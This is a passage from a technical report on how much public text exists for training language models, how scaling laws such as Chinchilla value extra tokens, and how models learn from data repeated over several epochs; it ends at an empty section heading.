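Common Crawl gives one measure of new public text. Its crawls between October 2025 and August 2026 each found between 479 million new addresses (*June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026) and 747 million (*October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025). A typical crawl finds about 650 million, which hold about 1.1 trillion tokens at 1,750 tokens per page. A year of monthly crawls would therefore add about 14 trillion raw tokens, of which perhaps 3 trillion would be usable if a fifth survives filtering.

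Common Crawl's count of new addresses is only a rough guide to how much people write. An address is new if the crawler has never visited it before, so a page from 2009 can count as new in 2026. Fresh text on a page the crawler has already visited doesn't count.

Villalobos and colleagues used a different approach and estimated that the indexed web grows by 0 to 10% a year. They found conflicting evidence. Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, even though the number of internet users grows by 2 to 4% a year and people keep publishing. One explanation is that old pages disappear about as fast as new ones arrive, since between 2% and 16% of links break each year. Another is that Google limits its index and drops the least useful pages. Growth of 10% would add 51 trillion raw tokens a year, or about 10 trillion usable ones.

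New writing can't keep up with the growth in training token counts. At 2.2× growth per year, a corpus the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would need 40 trillion more tokens in the first year. Paying people to write wouldn't help much. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate their wages at hundreds of billions of dollars.

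People write far more than this, but mostly where crawlers can't reach it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that internet users uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They attribute 165 trillion tokens a year to Meta's messaging apps alone. This looks like an underestimate, because they convert an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, while their own figure of 0.8 words per token gives 7.1. Adding closed platforms and private messages to the stock would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half at the growth rate they forecast. Using private messages would also be a serious breach of privacy, and no single company has access to all of them.

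Public websites are also closing to crawlers, though it is hard to say how much text this removes. Common Crawl's *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists pages from 37.1 million registered domains, and its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 33.1 million, a fall of 11% in six months with almost no change in the number of pages. The cause could be sites blocking the crawler or a change in how the crawler chooses pages. The number of new addresses rose slightly between the two crawls, so there is no sign yet of a collapse. Sites that start blocking crawlers remain in the older archives, so restrictions mainly affect text written from now on.

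Machine-written pages dilute the new text further. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. Most of that went into private conversations, but if a tenth had ended up on public pages, it would have roughly matched the amount of usable new human text. Filters like those DeepSeek used for V4 can remove the obvious cases, but DeepSeek doesn't report how much its filters caught. Text from before 2023 contains very little chatbot output.

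People are also writing less on some sites. Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer questions, received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak and fewer than 50,000 two years after ChatGPT came out, according to 凤凰网's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article on the supply of training text. The share of questions without an answer rose from 19.9% to 25.7%. The loss in tokens is tiny. Even at 1,000 tokens per question with its answers, 150,000 missing questions a month come to less than 2 billion tokens a year, about 0.005% of a 33-trillion-token corpus. The old answers are still available for training, but they don't cover new programming tools.

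### Scarcity by language

A worldwide total hides large differences between languages. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens of English, while its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, has about 3 trillion across more than 1,000 other languages, according to *EngGPT2* (2026). Both draw on 96 crawls. Their developers removed duplicates differently, which probably exaggerates the gap, but it is still large.

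Of the languages short of training text, Chinese has attracted the most attention. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese experts increasingly see a shortage of good Chinese text as a constraint comparable to the shortage of advanced chips. The messaging app WeChat and the video app Douyin don't share their data with outside developers, and publishers are adding bans on AI training to their terms. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for fields including manufacturing, healthcare and finance.

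The article's main statistic, that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content compared with nearly half for English, comes from W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). W3Techs counts websites, not the text on them, so a huge Chinese forum adds no more to the total than a small shop's home page. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from a group that studies languages online, estimates that Chinese accounts for 19% of web pages and English for 20%. Among the million most visited sites it puts Chinese at only 2.8%, but OBDILCI considers that list strongly biased towards European languages.

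If Chinese pages are of average length, a 1.3% share of the indexed web is about 7 trillion raw tokens, and a 19% share is about 97 trillion. If a fifth of that text is usable, a developer would have either 1.3 trillion or 19 trillion distinct tokens of Chinese. The higher estimate is probably closer to the amount of text that exists, but text inside closed apps or behind training bans doesn't help an outside developer, so the amount available could be much nearer the lower one.

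Despite the shortage of Chinese text, the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek have the two highest published token counts in the world, because they also trained on other languages, code and mathematics. A shortage of text in one language is more likely to limit what a model knows about the places where people speak it, such as local law or recent events, than how many tokens the model is trained on.

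## What scaling laws say an extra token is worth

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens, so it can be used to estimate how much extra text lowers the loss. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, fitted the most widely used one to the losses of more than 400 models they trained. For a model of fixed size, it predicts that going from 300 billion training tokens to 15 trillion lowers the loss by 0.10 to 0.15 nats, depending on whose constants one uses. Most of that reduction comes early, and later work has changed both the constants and the formula.

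### The formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can get below, A/N^α is the part of the loss due to limited parameters, and B/D^β is the part due to limited training text. A and B set the size of the last two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast those terms shrink as N and D grow.

The data term combines the effects of two limits. A model that makes one pass over D tokens learns from a limited sample of language and in a limited number of training steps. In one-pass training, the sample size and the number of steps always rise together, so the fit can't separate their effects. They vary separately only when a developer repeats text, which adds steps without adding to the sample.

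Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With these values, each doubling of the token count cuts the data term by about 18% and leaves the other two terms unchanged.

### Splitting a compute budget

Training compute is C = 6ND, so with C fixed, a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to train it on about 1% fewer tokens. The larger size cuts the parameter term by about α% of its value, and the lost tokens raise the data term by about β% of its value. At the best split, these two effects cancel:

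α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, both exponents are ½. With a hundred times the compute, the optimal model then has ten times the parameters and trains on ten times the tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters is 1/G² at every scale. If α is larger than β, the parameter term shrinks faster, so more of any new compute should go into tokens. The optimal ratio is sensitive to small differences between the exponents, because those differences compound over many orders of magnitude of compute.

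### From larger models to more tokens

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had found instead that the optimal number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the optimal number of tokens only as C^0.27. Given a hundred times the compute, a developer following their rule would make the model 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times as many tokens. They reasoned that larger models learn more from each token, so the best use of compute is to train a very large model and stop long before it has finished improving.

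Developers did roughly this for two years, which helps explain why token counts stayed flat between GPT-3 and Gopher. Microsoft and NVIDIA's MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but was trained on slightly fewer tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the split in three ways. First, they trained models of many sizes for four lengths each and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and found the size that minimized the loss. Third, they fitted the formula above to all the runs. The exponent for parameters was 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively. Repeating the fixed-budget method on the web corpus C4 and on program code gave 0.50 and 0.53.

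To test this at full scale, they took the compute that DeepMind had used for Gopher and spent it on Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla did better almost everywhere:

| Benchmark | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (average of 62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
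| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its training text, but Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and mix of sources, and more precise storage of its weights during training. In a test with a 680-million-parameter model, the optimizer and precision changes alone clearly lowered the loss. A smaller comparison, at 10²¹ operations per model, avoided most of these differences. In it, a 2.8-billion-parameter model sized by the new rule reached a lower loss than a 4.7-billion-parameter one sized by Kaplan's.

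The benchmark gains also understate what the extra tokens contributed, because training on them with the same compute meant using a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters. By the formula, the extra text lowered Chinchilla's loss by about 0.08 nats and the smaller size raised it by about 0.03.

### Why the two rules disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually reduce it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, so their short runs stopped before the learning rate had come down. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still gives a similar explanation.

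Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation and found that it accounts for very little. They reproduced Kaplan's procedure with models of up to 901 million parameters, then corrected one thing at a time. These are their results on a corpus of filtered web text:

| Procedure | Exponent for parameters | Optimal tokens per parameter |
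|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also count the output layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune batch size and optimizer by model size, without decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models should have finished training before then, so they needed extra tokens to get through it. This made small models appear to need many tokens and large ones relatively few. The fixed batch size had a similar effect, since small models took only a few hundred training steps.

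Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put more weight on how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the parameters that store a vector for each entry in the vocabulary. Embeddings are a tiny share of a large model's parameters, but Pearce and Song estimate that they make up half of a model with about 20 million parameters. When Pearce and Song removed the embeddings from Chinchilla's formula and restricted it to the model sizes Kaplan used, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

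In both explanations, Kaplan's rule came from extrapolating measurements on small models. Part of the jump in token counts after 2022 therefore corrected a mistake. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on more text than Gopher, and the extra text was already in its corpus. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates the compute-equivalent gain from replacing Kaplan's rule at 3.7.

### Correcting Chinchilla's constants

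The published Chinchilla formula has an error. It gives an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods in the same study give about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a chart in the paper, reading model size and compute from the position of each dot and loss from its colour. They dropped five outliers with very few tokens per parameter and refitted the formula:

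| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 |

The original fitting program stopped before it reached the best answer because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller number met its stopping condition. Hoffmann's team confirmed this. Rounding added to the error, since cutting β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

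The correction greatly changes the optimal split of Gopher's compute between parameters and tokens. The unrounded original constants give 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants give 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter, which is almost exactly the split used for Chinchilla.

The corrected constants are still uncertain. B has a standard error of 1,293, more than half its value, though errors in B and β partly offset each other. At 10²⁶ operations, Besiroglu and colleagues can only place the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters between 4 and 40.

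### A worked example

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of both Chinchilla and Llama 3 70B, and train it on 300 billion, 1.4 trillion and then 15 trillion tokens. These are about the counts for Gopher, Chinchilla and Llama 3. For the last of them, the corrected constants give

2,085.4 / (15 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 0.032

and the other values follow in the same way:

| Tokens | Data term, original | Loss, original | Data term, corrected | Loss, corrected |
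|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 0.221 | 2.00 | 0.132 | 2.03 |
| 1.4 trillion | 0.142 | 1.92 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 15 trillion | 0.072 | 1.85 | 0.032 | 1.93 |

With the original constants, the loss falls by 0.08 nats in the first step and 0.07 in the second. With the corrected constants, it falls by 0.06 and then 0.04. These falls would be the same for a model of any size, because the formula adds separate terms for model size and token count.

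The second step, from 1.4 to 15 trillion tokens, adds more than twelve times as many tokens as the first, from 300 billion to 1.4 trillion, but reduces loss by less. Each added token is worth roughly a fifteenth as much. Still, 0.04 nats is not trivial. The corrected formula predicts a gap of only 0.026 nats between Gopher and Chinchilla, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU, although its other improvements probably account for some of that.

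The two sets of constants differ much more on whether parameters can replace text. Suppose a developer has only 1.4 trillion tokens and wants to match the 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion. With the corrected constants, this would take about 630 billion parameters and slightly less training compute than the 70-billion-parameter model used, while with the original constants it would take about 11 trillion parameters and 15 times that model's compute. If the supply of text stopped growing, the obstacle therefore looks minor under the corrected constants but serious under the original ones, though both sets were fitted to essentially the same experiments.

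Both answers are extrapolations, so neither warrants much confidence. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the recovered Chinchilla runs go up to 16 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens. Only the token count in the example's first row falls within that range, and 15 trillion tokens is 47 times that maximum.

### Newer fits

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) checked whether the rule of 20 tokens per parameter depends on another ambiguity, in how the models' parameters are counted. The counts listed in the Chinchilla study differ from those calculated from its listed model shapes, by as much as 15% for some models. The optimal ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used. When they deliberately multiplied every count by the same factor, the optimal ratio changed but stayed constant across scales. Adding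 a fixed number to every count, which is roughly what including or leaving out embeddings does, made the ratio change with compute.

A more serious challenge concerns the form of the law. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, point out that adding the terms together assumes an extra token is worth the same to a small model as to a large one. On a public set of about 400 training runs, they found that it isn't. Raising parameters and tokens together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They therefore added one exponent, k:

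L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is Chinchilla's formula. With k below 1, extra tokens are worth more to a large model, whose parameter term is already small. Videau and colleagues estimated k at 0.31 from their own 134 training runs, then predicted the loss of three larger runs with up to 10.8 billion parameters. Chinchilla's additive law was off by 5.2% on average, and the new law by 0.7%.

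This could raise the value of extra text considerably. With the coefficients from those runs, the two steps in the worked example lower the loss by about 0.17 and 0.14 nats, compared with 0.07 and 0.06 under an additive law fitted to the same runs. These figures are rough, since they again extrapolate to 15 trillion tokens from runs of at most a few hundred billion. The size of the effect also varies between datasets. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1 and the extra exponent hardly improved the predictions.

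The new formula also changes the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, but the direction differs between the two sets of runs. On the public runs, the optimal ratio falls as compute grows, and one order of magnitude beyond the data it differs from the additive law's ratio by a factor of about ten. On the team's own runs, the ratio rises with compute. Twenty tokens per parameter is therefore reasonable for the models DeepMind trained in 2022, but a weak guide to the optimum for a much larger model trained on different text.

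### Why developers train past the optimum

Chinchilla's rule counts only training compute and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which is about 2N operations for every token the model reads or writes. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, included it by choosing a target loss and then minimising the total:

6 × N × D(training) + 2 × N × D(use)

For instance, a developer might plan a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expect it to process 10 trillion tokens over its lifetime. By their calculation, training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text would give the same quality and cut total compute by 28%.

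In the worked example, the 70-billion-parameter model is trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 tokens per parameter, which is far above the compute-optimal ratio. The corrected constants imply that a 186-billion-parameter model trained on 3.3 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with 42% less training compute. The smaller model takes 1.7 times as much compute to train but 2.7 times less to run, so the savings offset the extra training compute after it has processed about 11 trillion tokens in use.

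This matters when estimating the effect of freezing the text supply, because some of the growth in token counts has made models cheaper to run without making them better than a larger model could have been. In this example, more than three-quarters of the 15 trillion tokens make up for the model's smaller size. With the original constants the share is smaller, since the larger model would need 115 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion tokens. Developers of small models use even more tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

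Small models do keep improving at such ratios. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters, each on a single pass over its text. The smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the others were still improving at their highest tested ratios, which went up to 1,000. But when Chinchilla's formula was fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios, it overestimated the gains from additional tokens at extreme ones. This is consistent with Videau's formula, in which extra tokens are worth less to small models.

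### Harder fine-tuning

Overtraining may also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, an effect that pretraining loss doesn't capture. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took training snapshots of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. The snapshot at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterward it was more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks and about level with a snapshot from 1.5 trillion tokens.

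Their explanation is that longer training makes a model more fragile. They trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to the parameters of each. The longer a model had trained, the more its loss rose. Fine-tuning the models at the same learning rate had a similar effect. At first a model improves faster than it becomes fragile, but eventually the damage from fine-tuning outweighs the gains from extra pretraining. A lower learning rate delays this point but also limits how much the model can learn during fine-tuning.

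So far this looks like a problem for small, heavily overtrained models. The decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues didn't find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Some current models are well above that ratio. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was trained on 2,500 tokens per active parameter but only about 110 per total parameter, and the OLMo experiments can't show which ratio matters for a mixture of experts.

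### What the formula leaves out

D counts tokens regardless of their quality, so a page of spam adds as much to it as a page of a textbook. The formula's constants describe one corpus, tokenizer and way of training. When Sardana and colleagues fitted the same formula to all their runs, they got α = 0.18 and β = 0.24, about half and two-thirds of the corrected Chinchilla values. Text quality can also change the optimum. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a DeepSeek study in which better text favoured larger models with fewer tokens per parameter. The formula is more dependable when the training text stays the same and only the test text changes. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on other kinds of writing, such as books and Wikipedia, stayed higher than loss on the training distribution by a roughly constant amount as both fell.

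The formula also predicts only loss, which is a weak guide to individual skills. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, despite its lower loss. Across their 47 models, Sardana and colleagues found that a given fall in loss raised average scores more when the loss was already low, so a fall of a few hundredths of a nat may raise scores more for today's models than for those of 2020.

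Lovelace and colleagues emphasise that the formula assumes every token is new, which is its most important limit when the text supply is frozen. With U tokens and a single pass, the loss can't fall below E + B/U^β, however large the model. At 1.4 trillion tokens, this floor is 0.075 nats above E with the corrected constants and 0.142 with the original ones. A developer short of text would train on it repeatedly, but applying the formula to repeated passes would count the tenth as adding as much new information as the first. Scaling laws for repeated text replace D with a smaller effective count or add a penalty for overfitting, and their constants have to come from separate experiments.

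## Experiments on repeated data

Repeating a corpus adds training steps but no new text, so comparing repeated text with fresh text shows how much the new text itself contributes. It also shows whether developers could have run more epochs on their old corpora instead of collecting more text. A second pass teaches a model nearly as much as new text does, and passes up to the fourth teach roughly as much if the model isn't too large for its corpus. After a few dozen passes, more repetition adds almost nothing and can do serious harm.

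Researchers judge a training run that repeats data against two baselines. If a model makes four passes over 10 billion tokens, comparing it with a model that made one pass over the same tokens shows how much the three extra passes gained. Comparing it with a model that made one pass over 40 billion fresh tokens, which takes the same compute, shows how much it lost because 30 billion of its tokens weren't new. The same run can look good on the first comparison and bad on the second. If the supply of text stopped growing, the first comparison would show how much developers could still gain by repeating data, and the second how much they would lose by not having more new text.

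### Four epochs at little cost

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. They drew the training text from the web corpus C4 and nested the samples, so each larger sample contained all the text in the smaller ones.

The largest comparison in "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" used models with 8.7 billion parameters, each trained on 178 billion tokens. One model trained on 178 billion unique tokens for one epoch, and the other trained on 44 billion unique tokens for four epochs. The second model's final loss was 0.5% higher, a difference of about 0.01 nats. In a separate test on 19 language tasks, the average scores of models with 4.2 billion parameters stayed about the same for up to four epochs and were lower beyond that. Models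 trained for 44 epochs failed, with the loss rising midway through training.

These runs all held compute fixed. Muennighoff and colleagues also ran experiments that fixed the text at 100 million tokens and let compute grow. The compute-optimal model for a single pass over that text has only about 7 million parameters. Larger models and more epochs cut the loss by more than half, with the best results coming from models with 20 to 60 times as many parameters, trained for about 20 to 60 epochs. This takes an enormous amount of compute for such a small corpus, but it shows that a model can learn much more from the text than it does in a single pass.

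### The effective-data formula

To put a value on repeated tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each pass teaches the model a fixed share of whatever it hasn't yet learned from the text. Each pass is then worth a fraction 1 − δ of the one before, and R passes over U unique tokens are worth

U × [1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^(R−1)]

They replaced this sum with a smooth approximation:

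D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))

D′ is the effective data, which takes the place of D in the Chinchilla formula, and R* is a constant equal to (1 − δ)/δ. When R is small, D′ is almost the same as R × U, so repeated tokens count nearly in full. When R is very large, D′ levels off at U × (1 + R*). Fitting the formula to 182 of the runs gave R* = 15.39, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one. For four epochs, the effective data is

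1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) = 3.73 times the unique tokens

and the same calculation for other numbers of epochs gives:

| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of U | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 15.8 | 0.30 |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0 |

Going from 16 to 50 epochs triples the compute but increases effective data by only half. When Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text is usable, they multiplied the stock by 3 to 5 to allow for repetition. That multiplier is cautious by this standard, since it corresponds to between three and six epochs.

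The formula can't describe a run in which more epochs make the model worse, because D′ never falls. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore left most such runs out of the fit, arguing that a developer can always stop training early or use a smaller model. Even on the runs they kept, the formula explains only 78% of the variation in loss.

### Filling the gap with code

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested whether code could make up for a shortage of English text. They trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens, replacing a growing share of the English with Python. Average scores on the 19 language tasks held steady until code made up half of the training data, then fell quickly. Adding any amount of code improved scores on two tasks: writing sentences from structured facts, and keeping track of people and objects in a short story.

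On these tasks, 42 billion tokens of English plus 42 billion of code were as good as 84 billion of English. "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" suggests that a developer could double its corpus with code and then train on the result for four epochs, giving eight times as many training tokens with no expected loss in quality. This projection combines two separate findings. The doubling works only once, and only for a corpus that doesn't already contain much code. Llama 3's corpus, for example, was already 17% code. People write code too, so a freeze on all human-written text would cover it.

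Loosening the filters also provides more tokens, but it did not help in these experiments. Models did better when trained on the quarter of the text that most resembled Wikipedia, repeated about twice, than on enough unfiltered text to avoid repetition. Removing documents with overlapping passages and repeating the rest four times made no difference.

### Early warnings

Two other early studies suggested that repetition was far more harmful. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) repeated only a small part of the corpus. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, and in the main experiments 90% of these were fresh and 10% were copies of one small sample. When the sample was 0.1% of the total and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did about as well as one with 400 million.

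The damage was worst at an intermediate number of repeats. Repeating a large sample ten times or a tiny one many thousands of times did little harm. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that between these extremes, the sample is small enough for the model to memorize but large enough to take up much of its capacity. Consistent with this, the damage peaked at about the point where loss on the repeated text approached zero.

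Memorization also damaged the more general skill of copying text. The test measured loss on a paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times in a row, where a model only has to notice the pattern and continue it. When 3% of the training data was repeated, at the most harmful number of repeats, models did as badly on this test as ordinary models with a third of the parameters. On normal text, the harm was equivalent to making the model at most 15% smaller, so average loss can understate the effect of repetition.

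Xue, Fu and colleagues (*To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, 2023) repeated whole corpora many more times than Muennighoff and colleagues recommend. They trained T5 models, which learn by filling in missing words, on about 34 billion tokens once, 540 million tokens 64 times, or 130 million tokens 256 times. Repetition hurt larger models' performance more. When trained on the smallest corpus, the largest model did worse than the second-largest model trained on a corpus four times as large. Using Wikipedia instead of web pages didn't help.

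The results are less alarming given how little distinct text these models had. A base-sized T5 model trained on 130 million tokens repeated 256 times guessed 61.7% of missing words correctly, compared with 64.6% for one trained on 256 times as much distinct text. After further training on a question-answering benchmark, the first model scored 88.1 and the second 90.0.

### When more epochs raise the loss

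*Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) describes an extreme case, a model with 336 million parameters trained on just 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Its loss on held-out text reached a minimum of 4.89 nats after about five epochs, then rose to 7.61 by the 32nd. The effective-data formula would have predicted slow improvement throughout.

Lovelace and colleagues therefore added a separate term for overfitting, which is what happens when a model learns peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to other text. With R epochs over U unique tokens, their simplest version is

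L = E + A/N^α + B/(R × U)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh. The last term is the penalty, which rises with the number of extra epochs and with the size of the model relative to its text. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs, and found P = 0.023. With this one extra coefficient, their formula explained 95% of the variation in loss among repeated runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. On Muennighoff's published runs, which they hadn't used in developing their formula, it explained 94%, compared with 84% for the effective-data formula.

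A more flexible version with four coefficients fitted better still, at 99% on their own runs. In this version, the penalty grows faster than the number of extra epochs. Its estimated penalty is 0.135 nats for a model with 250 million parameters trained for eight epochs on 200 million tokens.

A good fit to existing runs doesn't guarantee good advice, so Lovelace and colleagues also tested what each formula recommends. They fixed the unique text and the compute, asked which model size and number of epochs each formula predicted would be best, and trained those models. Each cell below gives the recommended size and number of epochs, then the resulting loss in nats, converted from the perplexities they report:

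| Unique tokens and compute | Chinchilla | Muennighoff | Lovelace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280M, 12 epochs: 3.23 | 500M, 7 epochs: 3.17 | 700M, 5 epochs: 3.13 |
| 500 million, 1 × 10¹⁹ | 390M, 8 epochs: 2.94 | 550M, 6 epochs: 2.93 | 700M, 5 epochs: 2.92 |
| 500 million, 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700M, 10 epochs: 3.02 | 950M, 7 epochs: 2.96 | 2.2B, 3 epochs: 2.88 |

The formula with the overfitting penalty gave the best model every time, because it led to larger models trained for fewer epochs. Between the last two rows, the compute doubles on the same text, which made the model worse with the other two formulas.

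This contradicts Muennighoff and colleagues, who had advised developers short of text to increase epochs faster than parameters as compute grows. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the underlying Chinchilla formula. Muennighoff's team had used constants from DeepMind's experiments. Those constants explain 71% of the variation in the team's own single-epoch runs, while constants fitted to the runs explain 99%. With the better-fitting constants, Muennighoff's formula also favors larger models and fewer epochs.

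The decay constant R* also varies between sets of runs. Lovelace and colleagues got 7.8 on their own runs and 23.8 on Muennighoff's. The difference hardly matters at four epochs, where the effective data is 3.5 times the unique tokens with the lower value and 3.8 times with the higher one. At 50 epochs, the effective data is 8.7 or 21.8 times the unique tokens. The finding that repetition does little harm in the first few epochs is therefore much firmer than the ceiling of about 16. Stricter filtering doesn't seem to change how much a corpus can usefully be repeated, because the constant for the heavily filtered FineWeb-Edu was 7.5, about the same as for ordinary FineWeb. Stronger regularization cut the penalty from repetition by about 70%.

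### What a second epoch is worth

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated tokens without relying on a fitted formula. For each model size, they recorded the loss after one pass over different amounts of fresh text, which let them look up how much fresh text would have given the same loss as any run on repeated data. For example, if two passes over 1 billion tokens match one pass over 1.9 billion, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one.

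In models with 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh token. The value of tokens in later epochs depended heavily on the ratio of training tokens to parameters. By eight epochs, the average value of repeated tokens had fallen to zero or below at 5 tokens per parameter, but was still about 0.65 at 300 tokens per parameter.

Chai and Xiong call the point where repeated tokens are on average worth half as much as fresh ones the critical epoch count. It follows

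R(critical) ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D includes the repeats. This gives about 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. Model size made little difference beyond its effect on the ratio.

The effective-data formula with R* = 15.39 puts the same point at about 25 epochs. Part of the gap probably exists because Muennighoff and colleagues left out failed runs. The training methods also differ. Chai and Xiong used neither weight decay nor dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting, so their critical epoch counts may be too low for developers who use these methods.

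It makes sense that overtrained models tolerate more repetition. When each parameter has more distinct text to learn from, the model has less spare capacity for memorizing. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, found a similar pattern while testing a change to the standard architecture. In their fit, R* itself grows with the unique tokens per parameter:

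R* = 14.6 × (U/(100 × N))^0.45

This gives an R* of about 7 at 20 unique tokens per parameter and 22 at 260, which may help explain why other teams' estimates of R* vary so much. By those estimates, four epochs on the same data are worth 3.0 to 3.9 epochs of fresh data for a model with 134 million parameters.

Qin and colleagues had reported the opposite, that repeated tokens lose value as tokens per parameter rise. Chai and Xiong attribute this result to the method, which worked backwards from a fitted formula to estimate the amount of text. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths in the loss causes a large error in that estimate. When Chai and Xiong applied the same method to their own runs, the upward trend they had found disappeared.

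The effect of repeating data depends on the order of repetition and the type of text, as well as the number of epochs. In one experiment, Chai and Xiong split a corpus into pieces and repeated each piece many times before moving on, instead of going through the whole corpus on each pass. This raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a large difference for runs with identical text and compute. (A bit per byte is roughly 3 nats per token for ordinary English.) Shuffling the pieces between passes changed the loss by less than 0.01. The loss on code was much higher by the 16th epoch, while the loss on books did not rise.

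### Do larger models tolerate less repetition?

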